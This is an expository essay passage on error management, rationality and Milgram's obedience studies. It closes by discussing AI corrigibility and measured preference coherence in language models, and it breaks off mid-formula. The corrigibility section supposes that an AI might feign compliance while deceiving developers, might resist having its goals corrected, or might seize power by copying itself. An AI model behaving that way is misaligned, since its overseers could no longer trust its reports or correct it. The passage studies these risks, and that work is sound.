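A bird that flies off whenever a twig snaps is nearly always wrong, because there is seldom a hawk. It may still be following the best rule available, since a needless flight wastes only a few seconds and a hawk would kill it. Some psychologists defend many human biases in the same way, arguing that mistakes in one direction do less harm than mistakes in the other. Others think the biases suited conditions that no longer exist, or that simple rules work so well that it hardly matters whether the results are consistent.

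### When a false alarm costs less than a miss

Suppose that an animal hears a rustle, and that there is a probability *p* that a predator made it. Fleeing needlessly costs 1 unit, and failing to flee from a real predator costs 100, both compared with doing the right thing. If the animal flees, its expected cost is 1 × (1 − *p*). If it stays, its expected cost is 100 × *p*. Fleeing is better when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. In general, it pays to act when

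*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)),

where *C* is the cost of each error. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. It drops to 25% if a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, and to 10% if it costs nine times as much. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that the threshold falls fastest at first, so even a modest difference in costs can change behaviour a lot.

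The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares the body's defences to smoke detectors, whose false alarms we tolerate because a missed fire would be far worse. In an example from *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), running from a lion uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so it is worth running if there is at least a 1% chance of a lion. When the chance is exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 flights are unnecessary, even though the animal's defences are working properly. Nesse thinks this is why panic attacks happen without any danger, and why doctors can usually suppress a cough safely, though suppressing it after surgery occasionally leads to pneumonia.

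The animal weighs each outcome by its probability, as expected utility theory requires, so its behavior is coherent even if it often makes mistakes.

### Men's estimates of women's interest

In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) applied this reasoning to beliefs about other people. They argued that an ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in him lost a little time, whereas a man who missed real interest lost a chance to have children. Men should therefore have evolved to overestimate women's sexual interest.

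In one study, 289 undergraduates rated how likely it was, from −3 to +3, that a woman wanted sex if, for example, she kept smiling at a man at a party. The men's average rating was 0.12. The women's was −0.34 when they rated other women and −1.69 when they rated themselves. Women may understate their own interest and exaggerate that of their rivals, but the men's average was higher than both of the women's.

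Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate their sisters' interest in other men. Men did rate their sisters' interest at −1.03, about a point lower than that of women in general. But women rated their brothers' interest almost two points lower than that of other men, which the theory had not predicted. People of both sexes may simply be reluctant to think of their siblings in this way.

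Other studies have found the same difference between men and women, including *Evidence of systematic bias in sexual over- and underperception* (2014), a study of 308 Norwegian students. Researchers disagree about the cause. For *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest* (2019), Lee, Sidari and colleagues sent 1,226 students on three-minute speed dates. The students then rated their interest in each partner and estimated the partner's interest in them, both on a seven-point scale. Given the same actual interest from a partner, men's estimates were 0.44 points higher than women's. The gap shrank to 0.03 after the researchers accounted for the students' interest in their partners, openness to casual sex and ratings of their own attractiveness. Men were more interested on average, and both sexes tended to assume that the interest was mutual.

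Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, found something similar in 277 speed dates. Men overestimated their partners' interest more than women did when they wanted a second date themselves, but not when they didn't. However, *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* raises the possibility that men judge women's interest about correctly and that women understate it.

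If people of both sexes project their feelings onto others, we no longer need to assume that one error was worse than the other to explain why men's estimates are higher. Selection may still have produced the bias indirectly, by making men keener.

The theory is also hard to test, because it can explain either caution or boldness, depending on which error did more harm. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that past harms and benefits determine whether people follow "Better safe than sorry" or "Nothing ventured, nothing gained". But researchers often have to guess how large those harms were. In *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, Obrecht and Agrillo (2026) reviewed 83 studies of the bias toward overperceiving desire, in which the average participant was 22.9 years old, and called for research on men over 40. They note that the theory could predict a weaker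 bias in older men, because they are less fertile, or an equally strong one, because they get few chances and missing one would matter more. A study of older men therefore can't refute the theory unless its supporters first commit to one of these predictions.

### Biased actions and biased beliefs

McKay and Efferson object that when one kind of mistake is worse than another, this justifies biased actions but not biased beliefs. They imagine George Clooney in a bar, where a rejection is so much less bad for him than a missed opportunity that he should approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets, with an accurate belief about his chances, and be turned down 98% of the time.

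Haselton and Nettle avoid this distinction by counting someone as adopting a belief if they are "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that standard, Clooney believes that every woman he meets is interested in him, even though he would bet heavily against it.

The distinction matters because people use the same belief in many decisions. Someone who takes every rustle for a lion will run when they should, but they will also abandon a good campsite that is worth leaving only if lions are common. Someone who judges the risk correctly and has a low threshold for running will make the right decision in both cases.

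McKay and Efferson conclude that a biased belief can be useful only if something, such as the extra brain circuitry that accuracy would require, prevents people from forming accurate ones. For example, people hear approaching sounds as closer than they are. Ideally, they would judge the distance correctly and still move out of the way early. But if they can't judge it correctly, they are safer underestimating it than overestimating it.

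On this account, running from harmless noises can be coherent. An exaggerated belief about the danger from lions would be false, but it would be incoherent only if it contradicted the person's other beliefs.

### Sugar, gambling and past conditions

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that was useful in the conditions in which it evolved does harm in new ones, because selection has not yet adjusted it. A taste for sugar, the usual example, would have led our ancestors to ripe fruit and honey, and now it leads people to soft drinks.

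To support such a claim, we need evidence that the trait used to be useful, beyond the fact that we still have it. We have some for sugar. Peihua Jiang and colleagues reported in 2012 that a gene needed to taste sweetness no longer worked in seven of the 12 carnivore species they examined, and all seven ate only meat. Animals seem to lose the taste when they have no use for sugar, so selection probably maintained it in our fruit-eating ancestors.

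We also need evidence that the trait now does harm. Britain rationed sugar until 1953, and Tadeja Gracner and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who spent their earliest life under rationing were about 35% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes. But people who like sugar are incoherent only if, like the gym members, they plan one thing and do another when the time comes.

The belief that luck comes in streaks, which leads many gamblers to bet more after a win, is closer to a mistake in reasoning. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett argued in 2009 that people expect streaks because wild food comes in clumps, so someone who finds one berry will probably find another nearby. They asked American students and Shuar hunter-horticulturalists from Ecuador to search for fruit and other things in a computer game, guessing each time whether the next attempt would succeed. Success was as random as a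 coin toss, yet both groups expected streaks. The students expected fewer streaks when the game involved actual coin tosses, which suggests that experience can weaken the bias.

McKay and Efferson point out that in a random sequence every guess is equally good, so these players lost nothing by guessing as they did and may not have believed in streaks. They suggest telling players that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. If the first two attempts succeed, only 48 of the remaining 98 will be hits, so a player who guesses another hit is making a real mistake.

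They also suggest using a sequence in which hits and misses tend to alternate, so that anyone who expects streaks will lose. Tommy Blanchard, Wilke and Benjamin Hayden did something similar in 2014 with three rhesus monkeys, which gambled better when wins came in streaks than when wins and losses tended to alternate. The sample was very small, but the result fits the idea that the bias is much older than casinos.

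It is easy to invent past conditions that would explain almost any bias. People also commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting tails after a run of heads, and someone could explain this by saying that a bush runs out of berries as people pick them. Such explanations can be tested only if they predict something new. For example, people whose food is more clumped should expect longer streaks.

Where mismatch explains a bias, there is pressure to remove it, but that pressure hasn't had time to do so. Casinos are far too recent for selection to have adapted people to them, so the survival of gambling is little evidence of what the same pressure would achieve in a hundred thousand years.

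### Simple rules that beat fuller calculations

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and Ralph Hertwig defend ecological rationality, the view that we should judge a way of deciding by how well it works where people use it, not by whether the resulting choices are consistent with each other. One rule they study is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, they choose it. Otherwise, they go on to the next best clue.

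Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule in 1999 on 20 real-world problems, such as predicting which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared it with multiple regression, which calculates a weight for every clue. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Clues used, on average | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
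|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better on the cases it had learned from, but it had partly fitted accidental features that did not recur in new cases.

Rules of this kind can produce contradictions. Suppose someone compares three cities in pairs, using only the clues they know for both cities in each pair.

| Clue, best first | City A | City B | City C |
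|---|---|---|---|
| Top football team | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Regional capital | No | Unknown | Yes |
| University | Unknown | Yes | No |

Someone who compares the sizes of cities using one cue at a time can judge A larger than B because A has a football team, B larger than C because B has a university, and C larger than A because C is a regional capital. At least one of these judgements must be false. Such a rule can still be right more often than a method that never contradicts itself, and a person who needs accuracy then has no reason to give it up. On this view, the contradictions persist because people using the rule were never aiming for coherence.

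Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love replied in 2018 that take-the-best outperforms only weak methods. They proved that it gives the same answers as a Bayesian calculation with extremely strong prior assumptions, and that ordinary regression is equivalent to assuming almost nothing in advance. Calculations with moderate assumptions, which gave some clues less weight but ignored none, did better than either in all their simulations. This suggests that ignoring information helps only when the full calculation takes too much effort.

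### Whether incoherence is costly

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued more broadly that coherence is a poor general standard for judging decisions. They searched the research on violations such as intransitive choices and framing effects for evidence that the people who commit them end up worse off, and found very little. The small losses in the supermarket records support their argument, as does the speed with which Chu and Chu's subjects learned to avoid a money pump.

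One reply is that evidence of such losses is scarce partly because few researchers have looked for them. Among the Dutch households, people who chose more consistently were wealthier. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2007 that people who did better on a set of decision-making tests, one of which measured resistance to framing, had suffered fewer bad outcomes such as bankruptcy. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability. But the tests also measured other skills, such as following a rule correctly, so the study can't show that incoherence caused the harm.

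The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that supports coherence more directly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. We score her by squaring the difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and adding the two squares. Lower scores are better.

| | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
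|---|---|---|
| 70% rain, 50% no rain | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% rain, 40% no rain | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 10% rain, 90% no rain | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The coherent forecast of 60% and 40% scores better whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every possible case. A process that rewards only accuracy will therefore also push towards coherence. But the push is weak here, since the forecaster gains only 0.02 by becoming coherent. The last forecast in the table is coherent, yet on a rainy day it scores far worse than hers. A process that rewards accuracy would correct an error of that size long before it corrected a small contradiction.

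### Bias as a way to save effort

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths agree that people should not be judged by the standards of an ideal reasoner, but they argue that many biases still come from making the best use of limited time and computation. This view is known as resource rationality.

Their best-developed example is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the number they started from. Suppose someone's first guess is off by 64, and each step of further thought halves the error. Each unit of error costs them 1p, and each step takes 6p worth of effort. The first three steps save 32p, 16p and 8p, but the fourth would save only 4p, so they should stop after three, with an error of 8 in the direction of their first guess. If each unit of error cost 10p, they should take six steps, which would leave an error of 1.

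Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this in 2018 by varying the penalties for errors and for taking longer. As they predicted, people moved further from their starting point when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for taking longer was higher. Because the experimenters set these penalties, the results could have contradicted the theory. Without such control, anyone could explain a bias by assuming that avoiding it would take too much effort.

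Anchored estimates are incoherent because people answer the same question differently depending on their starting point. If Lieder and Griffiths are right, this incoherence should shrink when thinking takes less time or effort or when mistakes matter more, and an agent with far more computing power than a human should show less of it.

Preference reversal is a harder case for them. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain it as a form of anchoring, yet reversals remained common when other experimenters multiplied the stakes by 100 in play money. People who don't notice that their prices and choices conflict have no reason to put more effort into them, however much money is involved.

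## Obedience experiments and the survival of deference to authority

Many people knowingly follow orders they disapprove of, whereas gamblers who reverse their preferences usually don't notice that they are doing it. If deferring to others goes against the way capable agents reason, as Yudkowsky holds, then their obedience needs explaining, because most adults are capable of refusing. Psychologists have tested how far people will obey an authority and what makes them stop, while economists and anthropologists have tried to explain why people are still so willing to defer even though it sometimes leaves them worse off.

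### Milgram's shock generator

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what he described as a study of memory. Each received $4.50 for coming, which he could keep whatever happened afterwards. A rigged draw made every man the "teacher". The "learner" was a mild-mannered accountant working for Milgram. The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room while the teacher read out word pairs and gave him an electric shock for each mistake, moving up one switch every time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The shocks were fake, though each teacher first felt a real one of 45 volts.

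At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that he made no sound. The experimenter had no power to force a teacher to continue. If a teacher hesitated, he had four phrases to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1 person in 100 to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 participants, 26 did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five stopped there, and nine stopped between 315 and 375.

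Most of Milgram's participants were visibly distressed as they obeyed. They sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 laughed nervously. Milgram had to halt one session because the participant giving the shocks was having a violent seizure. Some called the shocks stupid and senseless. Milgram concluded that participants were often acting against their own values.

### What made people stop

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results. In 21 versions, obedience meant going to 450 volts, and 323 of 740 people (43.6%) did so. The rate depended heavily on the situation.

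| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the subject read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Subject had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
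| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Subject chose the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

The last row makes it unlikely that people enjoyed hurting the learner, since almost nobody went to the maximum voltage when left to choose. Pressure from other teachers to raise the voltage also had little effect without an order from the experimenter, with only 7 of 40 people going to 450 volts. Even when ordered to continue, most people stopped if they could see the learner or if others refused too.

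The prestige of Yale mattered less than textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved the experiment to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people still obeyed completely. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting after allowing for other differences between the versions of the experiment.

### Replications and doubting subjects

Modern ethics rules prevent researchers from repeating the full experiment. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, because most of Milgram's subjects who went past that point went to the end. Of Burger's subjects, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's in a similar version. In 2017 a Polish team found that 90% of 80 people obeyed up to the same point. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński (2017) told some subjects that they would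 swap places with the learner afterwards, which gave them a reason to fear revenge. These subjects obeyed as much as the others.

Milgram's critics doubt that his subjects thought they were hurting anyone. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019). In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded just after the sessions, in which most of the obedient subjects said they had continued because they believed the learner wasn't really being harmed.

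Other researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data reported in Scientific American that his subjects overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. In a questionnaire that Milgram sent out later, 56% said they had fully believed in the shocks, and another 24% had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. These figures are compatible with the finding that the doubters went further. Obedient subjects also had a motive to exaggerate their doubts afterwards, because doubting made them look better.

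Some of the participants who thought the learner was safe may have believed the experimenter's claim that the shocks caused "no permanent tissue damage", rather than seen through the deception. Accepting an authority's word about the facts is also a form of deference.

The experimenter also often went beyond his four phrases, as Haslam and colleagues note. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) adds that Milgram refined the procedure until it produced a lot of obedience. The 65% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people obey in general. The differences between versions are more informative, though each version had few participants and some were less believable to them than others.

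Other critics accept that people obeyed but dispute why. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) had 14 professional actors, each immersed in a character, go through five of Milgram's versions of the experiment. The more an actor identified with the experimenter rather than the learner, the further up the shock scale they went. Nearly all refused to continue when told they had no other choice, the prompt most like an order. On this account, people continue because they think the research is worthwhile, and bare commands work badly.

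### Whether obeying is incoherent

Milgram's subjects wanted to spare the learner and also to keep their promise to the experimenter. People with conflicting values can still have consistent preferences, and we would expect them to sweat and tremble when they have to give up something that matters to them. If a subject thinks that the research is valuable and that a reputable university wouldn't let anyone come to serious harm, he may prefer overall to continue.

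The way the subjects reached 450 volts is better evidence of incoherence. Each step added only 15 volts, so anyone who wanted to stop had to explain why this shock was wrong when the last one wasn't. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists the tendency to continue what one has begun among the explanations of Milgram's results, along with the social rule against openly defying an authority. The subjects resemble Tversky's car buyer, who kept accepting cheap extras. When Milgram described the experiment to 110 people and asked where they would stop, none expected to go beyond 300 volts. His subjects would probably have said the same beforehand.

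The effect of distance is harder to judge. Moving the learner from behind a wall into the subject's room cut full obedience from 25 people in 40 to 16, though the supposed shocks were the same. This would look like a framing effect if the subjects cared only about his pain. But seeing someone in pain also provides information, and it is reasonable to mind hurting a person who is looking at you.

Deferring to someone is not incoherent in itself, but an authority can exploit people's inconsistency to get more obedience than they would knowingly agree to, by asking for it in small steps and keeping the victim out of sight.

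### Simon's tax on learning from others

Even if deference is coherent, natural selection should remove it if it leaves people with fewer children. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a reason why this might not happen. He was trying to explain altruism, which biologists define as behaviour that reduces one's own number of offspring and increases other people's.

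Suppose everyone would have *X* children if nobody were altruistic. Each altruist has *c* fewer children, which lets people chosen at random have *b* more in total. If a share *p* of people are altruists, an altruist has *X* − *c* + *bp* children and a selfish person has *X* + *bp*. Selfish people always have *c* more, so altruism should die out.

Simon adds what he calls docility, a readiness to learn from other people. Most of us avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one, and accept advice about cholesterol without reading the medical evidence. Docile people acquire useful skills and other people's goodwill, which give them *d* more children. They also absorb teachings that benefit others at their expense, because they accept most of what they hear without checking it. So

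docile people have *X* + *d* − *c* + *bp* children,

others have *X* + *bp*,

and the difference is *d* − *c*. Docility spreads as long as *d* is greater than *c*. Simon compares *c* to a tax that society charges on the benefits of learning.

Suppose *X* is 2, *d* is 0.3, *c* is 0.1 and *bp* is 0.25. Docile people then have 2.45 children on average and others have 2.25. If society demanded a larger sacrifice, raising *c* to 0.4 without increasing *bp*, docile people would have 2.15 and would gradually disappear.

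A society can ask docile people for larger sacrifices as docility becomes more common, because each docile person then receives more help from the others. For example, suppose that a docile person who has *c* fewer children helps the rest of the population have √*c* more in total. If *p* is the docile fraction of the population, docile people have the most children when *c* is *p*²/4, which is 0.01 when a fifth of the population is docile and 0.25 when everyone is.

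Individuals would do better to keep the teachings that help them and reject the ones that harm them. Simon thinks people can't do this reliably, because they seldom know which are which, and because checking everything would use up much of what they gain by learning from others. Guilt and shame also make people obey rules they know are bad for them, even when nobody would find out if they broke them.

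Simon points out that docility would produce less altruism if people could tell perfectly which rules were for their own good. Knudsen, in *Simon's Selection Theory*, questions the assumption that social organizations know better than the individuals in them. If they don't, the fitness gain from docility, *d*, may be small.

Obeying an authority is only one of the things society teaches, and the model doesn't determine how much obedience a society will demand. Simon's own, milder examples are people who vote although one vote almost never decides an election, and employees who work hard for their firm's profits but receive little of them.

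### Following rules for their own sake

Guilt can operate without an audience because people come to care about the rules themselves. An internalized norm is a socially taught rule that a person follows for its own sake, even unobserved. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, turned Simon's idea into a genetic model. One variant of a gene allows people to internalize norms but reduces their fitness by a proportion *u*, because the necessary mental equipment is costly. A useful norm, such as good hygiene, raises fitness by a proportion *t*. Carriers who learn the norm do better than people without the gene if

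(1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) > 1.

In Gintis's simulations *t* was 0.3 and *u* was 0.05, which gives 1.235. A population in which everyone has the gene and the norm is then stable, but a rare gene may not spread unless something else helps it, such as a tendency for people to marry others like themselves.

Once most people can internalize norms, a costly norm can "hitchhike" on the useful ones. Let *s* be the share of fitness it costs, and *γ* the strength of pressure to adopt it from people other than one's parents, such as neighbours, priests and teachers. The costly norm lasts if *γ* is greater than *s*. But people also copy whoever is doing better, and if they do so at a rate *α*, the condition becomes

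*α* < (*γ* − *s*) / (1 − *γ*).

If *γ* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, the norm survives only while *α* is below about 0.29. Gintis warns against concluding that people can be taught any norm. No society has lasted long on the principle that people should contribute according to their ability and take according to their needs, and he suggests this is because people who ignored it did too well.

A calculating person could follow a norm when it benefits them and ignore it otherwise, but Gintis argues that people pursue what they want rather than trying to maximize their fitness. He adds that human culture changed too fast for inherited wants to keep up. A person who hasn't internalized a useful norm could imitate those who have, but often doesn't want to. Gintis knew of no confirmed case of internalization in other animals, though he thought dogs were a possibility because of their long domestication.

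In this model the norm becomes part of what the person is maximizing. A simple version of such a utility function is

*U* = (1 − *η*) × *π* + *η* × *v*,

where *π* is the personal gain from an action, *v* is the value of complying with the norm, and *η*, between 0 and 1, is how far the person has internalized it. If obeying costs 10 and complying is worth 15, the person obeys when −10(1 − *η*) + 15*η* is positive, which means when *η* is above 0.4. Someone with an *η* of 0.5 will give up 10 to obey an order and still maximize utility, so nobody can run a money pump on them.

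Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated groups of people who make decisions by maximizing a function in which norms initially have no weight. The ability to internalize norms evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily when groups encouraged their members to punish free riders, but encouraging only participation had little effect. Most people ended up with intermediate levels of internalization. In some cases, small minorities would make extreme sacrifices for the group whatever the cost, or were unaffected by norms. Milgram's subjects varied in a similar way, though he did not measure how far they had internalized any norm.

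### Competition between groups

A group can also teach norms that harm everyone in it. To explain why most norms aren't harmful, Gintis simulated 256 groups whose norms ranged from harmful to helpful. Groups with helpful norms grew faster and replaced the others. The share of people following a norm that required personal sacrifice rose from 10% to over 85%, and no group with a harmful norm survived.

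This is an example of cultural group selection, a theory that Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and colleagues have developed since the 1980s. According to the theory, groups with better norms win wars, attract migrants or inspire imitation. *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* (Richerson and Henrich, 2012) applies it to the institutions that help large groups cooperate.

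The theory depends on how much groups differ. Let *F* be the share of all the variation in a norm that lies between groups rather than within them. If following the norm costs a person *c* compared with other members of the group, and raises the group's success by *G*, the norm spreads when

*F* × *G* > (1 − *F*) × *c*.

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated *F* for neighbouring countries at about 0.08 for cultural values and 0.005 for genes. A norm that harms the people who follow it could therefore spread if its benefit to the group were about 12 times that harm, while a gene with the same effect would need a benefit about 200 times the harm. This is probably the best evidence that cultural selection between groups can be much stronger than genetic selection between them. But the cultural estimate comes from surveys, and people may not act as their answers suggest.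 Countries today also differ from the small groups in which norm-following probably evolved.

There is some direct evidence of groups replacing each other. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson reported in 1995 that between 2% and 31% of local groups in parts of New Guinea disappeared each generation. They calculated that a helpful norm would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way, so the process could explain slow changes but not rapid ones.

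Critics prefer explanations in which the individual gains. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2012 that groups don't reproduce the way genes do, and that people who sacrifice themselves for a group are often forced to, as conscripts are. The rules may also benefit only part of the group. *Authority matters* notes that norms often work against individuals' own interests and serve the interests of society as a whole or of its powerful members.

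Reputation may explain internalization as well. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, if hunters depend on sharing food, they should choose partners who enjoy sharing over partners who share only when it benefits them. People who really care about the rules will then find better partners. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby suggested in 2011 that even generosity to a stranger might benefit the giver on average, because people can't be sure they will never meet the stranger again. As with Nesse's smoke detector, one mistake does less harm than the other, since helping someone they never meet again is less harmful than losing a future partner.

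Punishment could also make cooperation worthwhile, but Henrich and Boyd point out that people who cooperate and leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. They think a slight tendency to copy the majority could solve this problem. Gintis adds that punishers may lose very little. Suppose that cooperating means giving up 10 units, that 50 people in a group of 100 are willing to punish, and that two people shirk. Each shirker must lose at least 10 units, and if punishers lose one unit for each unit of harm they inflict, the 50 punishers lose 0.4 units each.

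These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different behavior in people who are unobserved or too strong to punish. Such people should keep deferring if deference comes from an internalized norm, but stop if it comes from concern for reputation or fear of punishment.

### Groups that resist domination

In a 1993 survey of small societies around the world, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that many kept their leaders weak on purpose. People criticized, ridiculed, ignored or deserted men who gave orders, and in extreme cases killed them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate the leader. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, people belittle the meat that a successful hunter brings home so that he doesn't think of himself as a chief.

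The people in these societies do defer, but to the group and its rules rather than to one man. Boehm later argued, in *The moral consequences of social selection* (2014), that social selection helped shape human morality. People who bullied or cheated lost partners, or their lives, so those who could control themselves left more descendants.

Deference can also help a leader. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* describes a model in which people cooperate to produce something and then fight over shares of it, with winners becoming more likely to win again. If people can internalize norms, groups that start out equal turn into hierarchies whose members still cooperate. The ability to internalize norms, which lets a group teach its members to share, may therefore also help keep them working for a ruler.

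### What human deference suggests about corrigibility

Someone hopeful about corrigibility can point out that people learn to defer before they can judge whether they should. Parents use pride and shame, which work on toddlers, to teach respect for teachers, laws and institutions, and many people keep this respect as highly capable adults. Deference can therefore coexist with at least human-level intelligence, and parents can instil it without solving MIRI's toy problem.

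In one of the less famous versions of Milgram's experiment, the learner demanded that the shocks continue, but the experimenter told the teacher to stop, and all 20 teachers stopped. The teachers gave up nothing by stopping and were probably relieved, so this is only weak evidence about whether an AI system would obey an order to stop before it had finished a task it was trying to complete.

Milgram's other subjects disapproved of the shocks and gave them anyway, which shows that people can obey without changing their minds. This fits the view in *Simplifying Corrigibility* that humans largely resist having their values changed. It also suggests that developers could aim for an AI that accepts an instruction it disagrees with. But developers would also want to correct the AI's goals, and human obedience is little evidence that they could.

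Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on the same post, argues that accepting correction is natural for an agent that knows it is uncertain about its own goal. If an AI's goal is to want whatever humans want, and it knows that it doesn't yet know the details, then it learns from an order to shut down that it has made a serious mistake. Another commenter replies that obeying is natural only if the AI expects humans to remain more correct than itself even after it has gathered all the evidence. Milgram's results support both to some extent, because deference that comes from uncertainty weakens as the person learns more. His subjects often deferred because they assumed that the experimenter knew better, and they obeyed less when they could see the learner or when two experimenters disagreed.

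A third commenter there says that no evolved system really has a goal that points to someone else's wishes. Children come close in Gintis's account, since society fills in much of what they want. But that process slows down, and adults tend to defend the values they absorbed when they were young, whereas a goal that pointed to other people's wishes would change whenever the wishes did.

Deference also weakens when nobody is watching. When Milgram's experimenter left the room, full obedience fell to 9 in 40. Milgram later reported that some subjects gave the weakest shock while assuring the experimenter by telephone that they were raising the voltage. They lied for a good reason, but an AI system that did the same would be hard to correct, because its developers would believe it was complying.

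The largest difference is in power. In Boehm's societies the weak can correct the strong because even the strongest man has to sleep and can't fight everyone. Simon's mechanism also depends on a limitation, people's inability to tell which teachings leave them worse off. An agent that could learn from others and judge every teaching for itself would keep the benefit *d* and avoid the loss *c*.

Some powerful people accept correction. In stable democracies, generals obey civilian leaders who could not physically stop them, and presidents leave office when they lose elections. Their values are probably part of the reason. But a general who wanted to seize power would need thousands of soldiers to go along with it, many of whom would have learned to respect elections too. An AI system that could copy itself and do its own work might need far fewer people to cooperate.

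## How coherent today's language models are

Researchers now give language models many of the tests that psychologists and economists designed for people. In an early example, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. Andrews reports that the model's average cost-efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Later tests of many more models and kinds of choice have had more mixed results.

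### Rankings that predict choices

A common way to test a language model's coherence is to ask it many times which of two outcomes it prefers, such as saving the lives of people from one country or from another. Researchers then look for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In the usual statistical model, the further apart two utilities are, the more often the language model picks the better outcome. Suppose it picks A over B, and B over C, 84% of the time each. Then A is one unit above B, and B is one unit above C, so it should pick A over C about 98% of the time. If such predictions match answers that the researchers didn't use to estimate the utilities, a single set of utilities describes the model's preferences well.

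Mazeika and colleagues concluded in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. Larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility theory, as we would expect from Arbital's argument if greater size brings more optimization. The developers had not intended some of these values, such as ranking some nationalities above others.

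Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, asking about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. This is probably an easier test than Tversky's, because a model's choice between outcomes at opposite ends of its ranking will rarely vary, whereas Tversky chose gambles that were hard to tell apart.

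Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested directly for circular preferences. In June 2026 they asked twelve models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. No model preferred a portfolio that was worse in both respects. On an index of transitivity where 1 is perfect, eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

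Consistent models can still disagree with each other. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices with the utility function

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

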